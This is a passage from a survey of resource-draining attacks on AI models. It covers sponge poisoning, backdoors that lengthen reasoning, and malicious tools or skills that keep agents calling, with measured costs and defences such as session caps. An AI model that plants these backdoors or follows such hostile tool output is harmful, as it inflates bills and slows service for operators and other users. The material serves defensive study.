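| Everyday objects | VGG16 | 31% → 11% | 1.30× | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 23% → 3% | 1.26× | 94.7% → 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 29% → 4% | 1.35× | 93.3% → 93.2% |
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 33% → 2% | 1.46× | 76.2% → 78.1% |
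| Faces | VGG16 | 37% → 2% | 1.57× | 77.1% → 79.7% |

The attack removed between two-thirds and 96% of the saving. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on objects and traffic signs, and rose slightly on faces. Controlling 5% of the updates worked almost as well as controlling 15%, which matters for federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model and an attacker may control only a few.

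As with sponge images, the attack can at most cancel the saving. For the network with the largest saving, that would multiply energy use by about 1.6. The attack came close to that limit, so a better version could increase energy use only a little more. Cinà and colleagues expect answers to slow down too, but their experiments measured only accuracy and energy.

Poisoned models can be repaired, but the process is expensive. Cinà and colleagues retrained the poisoned networks with the activity term reversed, so that training rewarded zeros. This took 100 passes through the data, as many as the original training. On images of faces, the repaired networks used less energy than normal ones. On traffic signs, however, the repaired VGG16 saved only 9% of energy, compared with its original 29%, and lost almost three points of accuracy. The researchers conclude that discarding a poisoned model is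 cheaper than repairing it. Customers who outsourced training because they couldn't afford it probably couldn't afford the retraining either.

An attacker may not need to take part in training. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) produced a similar effect by editing the parameters of a finished model, using only a few data samples. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BitHydra, an attack that makes a language model more expensive to run by flipping individual bits in its stored parameters.

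### Measurements on phones and sensor models

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the attack on real phone processors. They had each phone classify the same long series of small pictures with a normal network and a poisoned one, and recorded how much battery charge each network used.

On the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then a recent processor, the normal version of one network used 16% of the battery and the most strongly poisoned version used 21%. A second network went from 16% to 20%. On the older Snapdragon 845, the differences were only two or three percentage points, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that newer phones are more vulnerable because their better AI accelerators normally save more energy, and poisoning reduces those savings.

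The phones' own voltage and current readings give much less support. For the network that went from 16% to 21%, average power rose by 12% on the newer processor, but the run finished 9% sooner, so total energy rose by only about 2%. By the same calculation, the second network used about 1% less energy than normal. Heat may have distorted the results, since phones slow down when they get hot, and the battery display shows only whole percentages. The test suggests that poisoning can drain a phone faster, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and poisoning did not consistently cause a delay.

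Evidence for wearable devices is weaker still. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that recognise activities such as walking from motion-sensor data. They report higher energy use and longer delays, but they ran the models on a desktop computer with a gaming GPU, and some readings were too small for their software to register. They also tested pruning, which removes the less important parts of a trained network. Removing 10% of the neurons considerably reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar. Pruning made normal models more efficient too, so a buyer could use it without knowing whether a model was poisoned.

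### Backdoors that lengthen reasoning

An attacker can slow a language model far more, because its output can grow many times longer. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) described models that keep writing when they receive a trigger. Endless text is easy to notice, so later researchers tried to lengthen only the reasoning and leave the answer intact.

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, planted such a backdoor in five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three versions of DeepSeek-R1, plus Marco-o1 and QwQ. The attacker can adjust the trigger to control how much extra reasoning the model does. In one test, as few as 20 poisoned training examples for each level were enough. The table averages the results for the five models at the higher of the two main settings. The baseline is the same models after similar training without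 poisoned examples.

| Questions | Output tokens | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 136 → 429 | 3.2× | 74% → 82% |
| Competition mathematics | 259 → 882 | 3.4× | 39% → 69% |
| Common sense and logic | 49 → 276 | 5.6× | 68% → 80% |

Some of the extra reasoning was useful, since it raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 30 points. Training on short worked solutions had probably made the baseline models too brief, and the backdoor partly corrected this. The largest increase for any model was only 654 tokens per question, about a tenth of what OverThink's planted problems added to o1's reasoning.

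Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadThink*, obtained much longer reasoning from six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The trigger multiplied reasoning length by 7 to 18 on competition mathematics and by 30 to 64 on school arithmetic. For a typical triggered request to the 32-billion-parameter model, running on four data-centre GPUs, they give these approximate figures:

| | Normal | Triggered |
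|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 10,000 |
| Time | 5–10 seconds | 3–5 minutes |
| Energy | 0.005 kWh | 0.13 kWh |

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a triggered request would cost about 2 cents. Occupying four expensive GPUs for several minutes probably matters more.

The BadThink attack kept final answers consistent only in the larger models, although the paper's abstract states that they stay consistent. Accuracy changed by at most 8 percentage points in the main tests for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but by more than 80 points on school arithmetic for two smaller models. These larger changes are more plausibly collapses in accuracy, which users would notice. The paper's formula would make them improvements, but then the original models could have answered fewer than one in five simple problems correctly. Each test used only 15 questions, so even the smaller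 changes are imprecise.

### What the attacker gains from a backdoor

In the BadReasoner scenario, a developer downloads the model from a public site and offers it as a service. The attacker then sends it requests containing the trigger, and the developer pays for the computation. The attacker could also get long replies from a normal model by sending it difficult puzzles, but the backdoor works reliably with simple questions that a filter would not normally block. In a comparison on one model, BadThink at least doubled the amount of reasoning in 94% of runs, while OverThink did so in 20%.

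A backdoor is more useful to an attacker when other people set it off. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could put the trigger in a popular prompt template or a document that an application retrieves. Ordinary users would cause the long replies, and customers who pay per token would be charged for them. The researchers did not test this in a working product.

### Defences tested against the backdoors

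Yi and colleagues told their models to answer as concisely as possible. On school arithmetic, this shortened the triggered replies by only 4 to 16%, leaving them more than twice as long as untriggered ones. Retraining on 100 clean examples didn't remove the backdoor either, although more extensive retraining might have worked better.

Liu, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish BadThink's triggered reasoning from normal reasoning by stylistic features such as sentence length and vocabulary variety. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method reached 89% on a cruder attack that repeated the original reasoning. The test shows that BadThink's text reads fairly naturally, but an operator could detect it much more easily by its length. The researchers recommend watching for sudden increases in tokens or delay when the answers remain correct.

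Other defences against reasoning backdoors look for errors in the reasoning. *Critical-CoT* (2026) tested its defence on arithmetic backdoors that insert a false step and change the answer, and *TraceGuard* (2026) checks reasoning for breaks in its logic. These methods may miss reasoning that is long-winded but valid, because it contains no such errors.

### What a buyer could notice before deployment

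Sponge poisoning affects every input, so measuring energy use on ordinary data can expose it. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) treats this as a weakness of the attack. But a normal reading is hard to establish. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, skipping zeros saved normal networks between 23% and 37% of their energy, depending on the network and the pictures. A buyer who accepted any saving of at least 23% would let an attacker raise the most efficient network's energy use by about 22%. A saving of only 2% would look suspicious, but an attacker who knows the buyer's limit can weaken the poisoning to stay within it.

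Adding a trigger to the energy attack would hide it better, but the effect so far is small. In *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers that used only 1.1 to 1.4% more energy on pictures containing a trigger than on ordinary pictures.

Overthinking backdoors are harder to find in advance because the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Without the trigger, the BadReasoner models' average output stayed within 37 tokens of the baseline. One model wrote 87 tokens instead of 50 on common-sense questions, but a buyer with no clean copy for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything.

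Once the model is in use, an average can still hide the attack. If a share *q* of requests contains the trigger and each uses *A* times the normal amount of energy, average use rises by a factor of

1 + *q*(*A* − 1)

BadThink's figures give *A* = 26. If one request in 1,000 were triggered, average energy use would rise by only 2.5%, which normal changes in traffic could easily mask. The attack would be obvious in records of individual requests, where a few replies would have 10,000 tokens and most would have about 300. If 2.3% of requests were triggered, average energy use would rise by 57%, as much as in the worst case of sponge poisoning.

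### Whether anyone has used these attacks

None of these studies reports a sponge-poisoned model or an overthinking backdoor in real use. The researchers made all the models they tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite the disruption of DeepSeek's service after the launch of R1 as a real example of excessive computation, but they attribute it to heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation reasoning requires, not to an attack.

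Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reasoning* that reasoning backdoors are limited in practice because attackers need access to training data or customisation. That is a serious obstacle when a company trains its own model, but a much smaller one when a developer downloads a stranger's model. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because anyone who tests only a model's accuracy would be unlikely to find a backdoor.

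## Tools that keep an agent calling

To make a chatbot waste computation, an attacker has to lengthen its replies. With an agent, the attacker can also make it call the model more often. This doesn't require tampering with the model, because the results an agent gets from its tools influence whether it continues.

### Why a limit on each reply doesn't limit the task

An agent's loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool request, according to Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works*. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, because the model can request another tool after each result.

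The table follows a worked example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, in which a developer asks an agent to check a software project for security problems.

| Request | New text the model reads | Tokens it writes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task (about 20 tokens) | 5,000 | Asks for a list of known flaws in the project's components |
| 2 | The list (2,800 tokens) | 4,000 | Asks for a search of the code |
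| 3 | The search results (1,200 tokens) | 6,000 | Writes its report and stops |

The software sends three requests, and the customer pays for each. The model writes 15,000 tokens in total but no more than 6,000 in any one reply, so a limit of 8,000 tokens per reply would have no effect. If the search results had led the model to search again, the software would have sent a fourth request, and perhaps a fifth.

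If a limit allows *L* tokens per reply and the agent makes *N* requests, then

tokens written ≤ *N* × *L*

The limit caps *L* but not *N*. An agent that made 200 requests and wrote 5,000 tokens each time would never reach the limit, but its million output tokens would cost $40 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. Input adds to that cost because each request includes the conversation so far. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines this charge.

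Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also lets a developer cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent on a whole task. According to Anthropic, neither cap applies unless the developer sets it.

### A server that holds back the result

In January 2026, researchers published an attack that raises the number of requests. The attacker runs a tool server that agents use for an ordinary task, such as converting units. The tool has the same name, accepts the same requests and eventually returns the same result as a legitimate one, so the user gets a correct answer. Only its descriptions and messages differ. They lead the agent to make several extra calls, and to write a lot in each, before the server returns the result.

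The attack works because agents often have to follow multi-step procedures. Legitimate tools also return messages that a job is still running, that details are missing or that a badly formatted request was rejected. The model usually has no other information about how many steps a tool needs, so it relies on the tool's responses.

The researchers tested six open models on tasks that normally need only one tool, drawn from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. The table shows four of the twelve results.

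| Model and tasks | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× |
| Llama 3.3, BFCL | 195 | 77,052 | 395× |
| Qwen 3, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102× |
| Seed, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× |

The researchers describe the 658× as an increase in cost per query, but it is a ratio of output tokens, and a real bill would also include input tokens. Mistral Large had the highest factor despite writing the shortest output of any attacked model, because it normally writes only 87 tokens for these tasks. Seed's output under attack was almost 50% longer, but its factor was only a tenth as large. The abstract gives a figure of more than 60,000 tokens, which is true of every result except Mistral Large's highest-factor one.

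The researchers limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, so none of these totals could have come from a single reply. Under the same limit, OverThink's planted problems produced at most about 13,000 tokens. Repeating the planted problem over six tool calls raised the maximum only to about 15,400, so extra calls alone didn't account for the higher totals. The malicious server also made the agent write at length in each call.

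The researchers used an automated search to improve the server's wording, which mainly made the attack more reliable. A version written by hand had already drawn 33,000 to 71,000 tokens. They counted the final version as successful on 76 to 96% of queries, while the same models normally completed 84 to 100% of the tasks.

The extra work also raised energy use. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, which would cost about 47 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The text of running requests took up between 35% and 74% of the server's memory, up from below 1%. Another task on the same machine ran 35 to 66% slower. OverThink's single replies slowed that task by at most 20%, so a long agent session seems to burden other users more than one long reply does.

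All of this happened in an emulator, where the tools returned placeholder results instead of contacting real services. Each task involved only one tool. The researchers warn that working agents, with more tools and longer tasks, might behave differently.

### Fourteen malicious tools in a coding agent

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen Code, an agent that programmers work with. It has 13 built-in tools, and the researchers connected two ordinary tool servers that offered 31 more. They then added 14 malicious tools, which prompt the agent to repeat, check or refine its work, or to take on a side task, and then send it back to an earlier step. Each request resembles one that a legitimate tool might make. The waste is visible only in the sequence of steps, as the agent keeps returning to ones it has already completed.

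On seven programming problems, average token use rose by factors of 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. These figures include both the tokens the model read and those it wrote. MiniMax-M2 had the largest increase, from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. Average running time rose by a factor of up to 27.5.

The extra work was very unevenly spread. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one problem, 971 times its normal amount. At $2 per million tokens, the input price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, that would cost about $246 instead of 25 cents, before any discount for text the model has already read. With only seven problems, one such case can largely determine the average, so the average is a poor guide to the worst bill an operator should expect.

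Lee and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 turns per session and 20 tool calls per turn, so an agent could make up to 20,000 calls in a session. Some runs still reached a limit and produced nothing.

The effect was smaller on a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, where token use rose by a factor of at most 14.59. The agent's accuracy often stayed the same on graduate-level science questions, but it collapsed on short programming tasks for three of the models. A user would have noticed a problem on those programming tasks. The researchers tested only models they could run themselves, because deliberately causing loops on a commercial service could break its terms of use.

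### A test on a working assistant

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, handle files and search the web. Their malicious skill for fetching the latest BBC headline made the agent go through a series of unnecessary verification steps first.

The first version of their study, from March 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported that token use rose by a factor of 6 to 7 when the agent still delivered the headline. A normal request used about 28,000 tokens of context, and the two successful attacks used about 125,000 and 190,000. These are increases by factors of about 4.5 and 7, so only the larger one matches the reported range.

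The revised version, from November 2026, covers three models and uses actual bills. Input tokens rose by factors of 2.74 to 16.40. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost of a request rose nearly fifteenfold, from 1.9 cents to 28.6 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose by a factor of 5.4, from 18.7 cents to $1.01, and the agent failed to complete the task. Despite the smaller factor, the attack added more to the cost with Claude (82 cents) than with Gemini (27 cents). With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cost rose by a factor of about 2.8.

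Real agents can do things that the January emulator did not allow. In the March tests, the skill required a long text at each step, and Gemini twice made mistakes while writing it. Without being told to, the agent then wrote a one-line program to produce the text, which reduced the output for that step from about 1,000 tokens to about 30.

The same freedom led another run to use more tokens. When Dong and colleagues increased the skill's demands, the agent failed repeatedly and concluded that the skill was faulty. It then tried the ordinary skill, searched the web, shut down stuck processes and tried the original service again. It used about 249,000 tokens over more than 11 minutes and never delivered a correct answer. The successful attack that used 190,000 tokens had taken less than two minutes. A study that measured only successful attacks would have left out the run that used the most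 tokens.

Whether the owner notices the attack depends on how they use the assistant. In a chat application such as Telegram, OpenClaw displays every tool call, so the repetition is obvious. Its terminal interface shows only short progress notes, which can make the attack look like an ordinary multi-step task. A scheduled job may show nothing, in which case the owner learns of the attack from the bill.

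### Why the factors range from 3 to 658

Part of the difference comes from which tokens the researchers count. The table shows how much this matters for the larger of the two successful attacks in the March test of OpenClaw.

| Measure | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 425 | 14,000 | 33× |
| Input tokens | 3,600 | 25,000 | 7× |
| Total context | 28,000 | 190,000 | 7× |

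The January emulator study counted only output. The attack on OpenClaw increased output by a factor of 33, which is still well below the emulator's results but much closer to them than the factor of 7 is.

As with OverThink, the multiplier depends as much on the baseline as on the number of tokens the attack adds. A personal assistant reads thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before it does anything, while the emulated agents had very little to write. Adding 60,000 tokens to a task that normally takes 87 would multiply the total by 691, but adding them to a task that normally takes 28,000 would multiply it by only 3.1.

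The settings also differed. Dong and colleagues point out that agents in the emulator could call only the malicious tool, so they couldn't take a shortcut. Dong's team also chose milder demands than the emulator study, to keep the skill plausible. But the increase can be large even in a realistic agent. Qwen Code had 44 benign tools available and used up to 142 times as many tokens, probably in part because its limits were so high.

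The choice of model can matter more than the design of the attack. The same 14 tools multiplied Qwen Code's token use by 5.5 with one model and by 142 with another. Operators can't use these multipliers to estimate their own risk without testing the model, tools and limits they use.

### A status report that never says "finished"

The malicious tools described so far create extra work by requiring unnecessary steps. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) found in *OverServe* that an honest status report can have a similar effect.

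The target is a company that sells business software by subscription. The price includes an agent, so the company pays for any extra model calls. The attacker is a customer who is allowed to add a tool from another supplier.

In one test, the customer asked the agent to create a message channel for a team and make sure that a background update of the staff directory had finished. Each time the agent called the added tool, it promptly reported the update's true status. But new changes kept arriving, so the update stayed unfinished, and the agent kept checking after it had created the channel.

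With no changes waiting, the agent made five tool calls. With changes still waiting, it made 200 in each of three runs, and stopped only because the researchers had set a limit of 200 rounds. In a similar test with a limit of 40 rounds, it made 40 calls. When a loop would not end by itself, the amplification factor is roughly

calls allowed by the limit / calls normally needed

which gives 200/5 = 40 in the first test and 40/5 = 8 in the second. The factor therefore depends mainly on where the operator set the limit.

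The researchers then varied the background process to find out what made the agent continue. The table gives the median number of calls over three runs, with a limit of 40 rounds.

| Condition | Tool calls | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| No new changes | 5 | The agent finished |
| Ten changes, then none | 37 | The agent finished |
| Changes throughout | 40 | The limit |
| Changes stop after 45 seconds | 40 | The limit |
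| Changes throughout, but the tool tracks only those present at the first check | 22 | The agent finished |
| No status tool | 7 | The agent finished |

The loop occurred only when the agent had both the tool and the request. Given the tool but only the original task, the agent made four calls and never used the tool. It made seven calls and stopped when it had the request but no tool.

The test in which the tool tracked only the earlier changes suggests a fix, which is to have the agent wait only for changes made before a set time, such as noon. Those changes should eventually go through, whereas a busy company's directory may never be fully up to date. The agent would then sometimes report success while newer changes were still waiting, but this is usually what a person would mean by the request.

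The simulated service also probably fell further behind than a working one would. In the tests shown in the table, a new change arrived every three seconds, but the service took four seconds to process each one, so the backlog grew by about one change every 12 seconds and could not clear while changes kept coming. A real directory would normally catch up overnight. For the wider benchmark tests, the researchers set the status to "finished" or "pending" instead of running a real process.

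When the tested agents found the update still running, they checked again almost immediately, and each check required another call to the model. An agent could instead wait longer before checking again, as a person might, or report that the channel was ready and the update was still in progress.

### How large the effect was across tasks

Yu and colleagues tested four main models on selected tasks from several collections. On five collections of business tasks, resource use rose by an average factor of 10.30 (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large ratios). The average factor was 19.30 for Qwen3.8-27B and 4.07 for Claude Sonnet 5. These averages probably overstate the typical effect, because for three of the five collections the researchers used the largest count recorded under attack instead of the median.

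Sonnet 5 had the lowest average on the business tasks but produced the study's largest factor, 93.88×. This came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where its requests rose from 29 to about 2,722. The researchers limited each run to 60 steps, so the agent must have averaged at least 45 requests per step. An agent that can write programs can make many requests in a single step, so a limit on steps does not cap the number of requests.

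The number of calls can also overstate the cost. In a separate comparison on two tasks, the attack made the agents use a median of 8.70 times as many tokens in total. Most of the increase came from rereading the conversation at each call. Without the repeated text, estimated usage was 1.62 times as high. The increase in the bill would depend on the model provider's discount for text it has already processed.

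All the attacked runs passed the checks for the original task. But those checks did not cover the added request, so an agent could pass with the directory update unfinished. An operator who checked only whether the channel existed would see a successful job and miss the extra 195 calls.

### Checking each part and limiting the whole

Filters that look for suspicious content did poorly. In the January study, a filter that flags improbable text found the malicious server's messages no stranger than ordinary tool descriptions. The researchers also asked the model to watch its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models review the whole session. Each of these checks flagged less than 3% of attacked sessions. They often caught OverThink, because its planted puzzles have nothing to do with the user's task, whereas the server presented its extra steps as part of the job.

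Shortening the model's reasoning did not reliably help either. Lee and colleagues tested NoWait, a method that stops a model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce further doubt. NoWait can shorten each step, but the malicious tools add more steps.

Caps on the tokens and tool calls used in a whole session worked better in the January study. They limited the cost, but the attack still succeeded for most models because the agent used as much of the allowance as it could. An operator who allows ten times the normal use can still pay ten times the normal cost on every attacked task.

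Lee and colleagues suggest vetting tools before adding them, monitoring the cost of each session and limiting how often tools can trigger further calls. Dong and colleagues propose token budgets for individual skills and limits on the length of skill files, but leave testing these defences to future work. Their finding about failed tasks suggests that a budget for one skill would not be enough, since much of the token use came after the agent had abandoned the skill and turned to other tools.

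*AEGIS* (2026) proposes restricting the values an agent may put into individual tool calls, because a request that looks valid can still start an operation that uses a lot of resources. This could prevent an agent from starting one huge job, but it would probably do little about 200 small status checks, each of which is legitimate and uses few resources.

Yu and colleagues did not run their benchmark tasks with defences in place, but their results show why approving each component is not enough. A reviewer could correctly find that the status tool reports accurately, that each call to it ends, and that a customer might reasonably ask for the update to finish. But the number of times the agent checks depends on how long the background process takes and when the model stops checking, so the company also needs a limit on calls and spending across the whole task.

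## Tool output that is billed again on every turn

In the OverServe comparison, most of the extra tokens came from rereading the conversation at every call. The conversation includes every tool result, so the customer may pay for a result dozens of times, even if the agent uses it only once. *Persistent Billable State*, published in September 2026, examines how a malicious tool server can exploit this.

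In the study's example, an agent searches for a report. The tool returns a batch of partial matches and suggests looking at the next page, as a genuine search tool might. Each page the agent fetches stays in the history. Some model providers store the history so the developer's software doesn't have to resend it, but they can still charge for it as input on every call.

### How the repeated input adds up

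Suppose the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* more. The second call then contains *P* + *T* tokens, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the *N*th *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Adding up all *N* calls gives

total input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

If the first call contains 2,000 tokens, the average result is 1,000 tokens and the agent makes 50 calls, the total is

50 × 2,000 + 1,225 × 1,000 = 1,325,000 tokens

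This is 662.5 times the input of the first call, although the tools added only 49,000 tokens. The customer pays for the first result 49 times but for the last only once.

In this example, doubling the size of every result would raise the total to 2.55 million tokens, but doubling the number of calls would raise it to 5.15 million. Once the history fills the model's context window, each call is billed for at most one full window, so the total then grows only in proportion to the number of calls.

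### What cached-input prices change

Providers charge less for text they have recently processed. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored results and fully process only the new text at the end. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that without this reuse, the service would reprocess the full history on every turn.

Input read from the cache is much cheaper than new input. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input, a fortieth of the price. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input to GPT-6 Astra, and a twentieth for some enterprise customers using GPT-6.2 Astra. Storing text in the cache can cost extra. Anthropic adds 25% to the input price for five minutes of storage and 100% for an hour (*Claude Model Pricing*, 2026).

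The table shows what the example above would cost at Fable 5.2's prices, assuming that the cache works perfectly and that storing text in it costs 25% extra. It excludes the cost of the model's output.

| Calls | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of cached cost due to rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $10.60 | $0.76 | 33% |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $41.20 | $2.02 | 50% |
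| 200 | 20,300,000 | $162.40 | $6.03 | 67% |

Caching reduces these bills by more than 90%, but the model still rereads the same amount of history. Making four times as many calls costs almost eight times as much, and rereading makes up a growing share of the bill. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) proposes charging separately for stored text, which would make the cost of a long session grow roughly in proportion to its length.

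The cache doesn't always work this well. Stored text expires, and switching to another model means processing the whole history again. *Persistent Billable State* reports that in 20 test sessions on Mistral's service, 58% of the input came from the cache, which halved the cost. In 20 sessions on Groq, which runs open models, only 2% came from the cache, and the saving was less than 1%.

### Honest tasks grow the same way

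Rereading an agent's history also costs money when the agent is doing useful work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though one output token costs as much as 50 cached ones.

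*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 recorded runs of coding agents, whose median length ranged from 60 to 134 turns depending on the agent and model. Doubling the number of turns multiplied the estimated cost by about 2.3. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while the average size of a tool result accounted for only 4%. This is partly because every turn adds a charge. But the most expensive runs tended to have smaller tool results than the cheapest ones, so limiting the size of each result would not have addressed what made them expensive.

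Kumar reconstructed the costs from the recorded conversations, without the actual bills. A calculation that ignored the caching discount would overstate the cost by a factor of about 7 if caching worked almost perfectly, and by a factor of 2.4 if it worked at 75% efficiency.

### A factor of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

*Persistent Billable State* reports 243 runs with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The runs included attacks and, for comparison, ordinary tasks. The largest amplification factor was 14,293×, from an attack on Mistral Large.

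This factor is the total number of input tokens in a session divided by the number in its first call. It therefore doesn't compare the session with normal token use for the same task, and ordinary tasks also have high factors. For five of the six model families, the median for ordinary tasks was between 24 and 55, and one ordinary run reached 209.

The attack factors were so high partly because the first calls were tiny. The opening message was only 2 to 10 tokens long. Dividing the formula for total input by *P* gives

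factor = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/(2*P*)

so a small *P* makes the factor very large. The table keeps the 50 calls and 1,000-token results from the earlier example and changes only the size of the first call. The costs use GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, without caching.

| First call | Total input tokens | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1,230,000 | 12,300× | $2.46 |
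| 2,000 tokens | 1,325,000 | 662.5× | $2.65 |
| 28,000 tokens | 2,625,000 | 94× | $5.25 |

The session with the largest factor has the smallest bill. A session whose first call is 28,000 tokens, about the size of a normal OpenClaw request in the Clawdrain tests, has a much lower factor but costs twice as much.

The researchers could calculate the cost of 78 sessions, 69 of them attacks. The median attack cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40, while the most expensive of the nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. These figures use list prices with no discount for cached text, so the actual bills may have been lower. A single user might not notice a few dollars, but a thousand sessions like the most expensive attack would cost $3,400.

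Much of the gap probably comes from how long the attacks kept the agents working. In a separate test that accounted for caching, the researchers compared an attack with ordinary sessions that made the same four tool calls. The attack cost 25% more on Groq and 31% more on Mistral.

### Three ways to raise the cost

A malicious tool can increase the stored input by returning more text, the generated output by getting the model to write more, or the number of turns by giving the agent a reason to make another call. These effects can reinforce one another, because a long reply can be billed once as output and again as input on every later turn.

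The most direct attack on stored input cost an average of $1.43 across 16 priced sessions. An attack that sent the agent from one tool to another averaged 48 cents, and one that lengthened the model's output averaged 29 cents. The two lower averages come from only three sessions each, so they are weak evidence about which attack does the most damage.

Some models stopped early without any outside limit. Llama 3.3 ended all nine runs of the direct attack within two turns. When the researchers cut recorded attacks short after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected model families shrank from a factor of about 4 to about 1.5. This suggests the models differed mainly in how long they continued. But results varied widely between runs of the same model, so an operator can't rely on the model to stop in time.

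### Keeping, compressing or deleting the history

An operator could avoid paying for old results by deleting them, but the agent may need them later. The researchers compared three ways of handling the history on 12 tasks in each of two groups, using Groq and Mistral. They kept every result in full, replaced old results with a note marking where they had been, or replaced them with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary software wrote the summaries by fixed rules, without extra model calls.

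In one group of tasks, each new result repeated the important facts from earlier ones. On Groq, keeping everything cost 22% more than deletion and 21% more than compression. On Mistral, it cost 36% more than deletion and 30% more than compression.

In the other group, each step supplied a fact that the agent needed later. The table shows the results for these tasks.

| | Groq | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
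| Tasks completed with deletion | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Tasks completed with compression | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Extra cost of keeping everything, compared with compression | 29% | 33% |

Agents that kept the full history completed at least 10 of the 12 tasks on each service, so compression saved money with little or no loss of success. The saving was only about a hundredth of a cent per task because the tasks were short. It should be larger in long sessions, where the agent would otherwise reread each result many more times.

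Real work is harder to compress than the test tasks, which had distinct facts that a simple program could extract. An error log or web page may contain one important detail that nobody could have identified in advance. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested summaries written by language models on tasks that an agent could reliably complete with its full history. After compression, the agent completed an average of only 56.7% of them.

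*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a much smaller loss for models with context windows of a million tokens, whose scores barely changed when compression began at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. But in records of real programming sessions, the summaries were far more likely to leave out instructions on how to work, or what not to touch, than descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore finish its task after forgetting a restriction the user had set, and a test of the finished program might not reveal this.

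Simply deleting old tool results can work when the agent rarely needs them. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) hid old results from coding agents and reduced costs by 51 to 57% in four of five setups. The share of problems solved rose in three setups and fell by about a tenth in the other two. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the removed information.

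Compression can also interfere with caching. If the software changes an early part of the history, the text after it no longer matches the stored version. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) counts all the input after such a change as new. For a history of 50,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, a change near the beginning would raise the cost of the next reading from 1 cent to about 40 cents. Software can avoid most of this extra cost by shortening each result soon after the agent has used it, before much more text follows. The same study notes that compressing the history only when it reaches a set size limits how long a prompt can get but not the total number of tokens, because the agent can keep making calls.

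### Four controls before the next call

Compression makes each call cheaper but doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes. *Persistent Billable State* therefore adds four controls to the host, the software that runs the agent. The host checks them after a tool returns its result and before sending it to the model, so it can stop the session before the next charge. The table gives the middle of the three settings the paper tested.

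| Control | When the host stops the session |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | The input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in the session |
| Growth | The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens since the last call, or by more than three times the size of the first call |
| Tool use | The agent exceeds 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn or 15 calls in total |
| Spending | The total cost exceeds 10 cents |

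The comparison with the first call applies only to increases of more than 2,000 tokens, to avoid false alarms when the first message is very short.

The researchers applied the controls to records of 41 multi-turn attacks. At all three settings, the controls stopped every attack, and the growth control usually acted first. But they can't recover money already spent, and one attack had cost 12.8 cents before the host stopped it. In a live test with 25 attack sessions, the controls stopped 23 before the next model call. The other two sent more text than the provider would accept.

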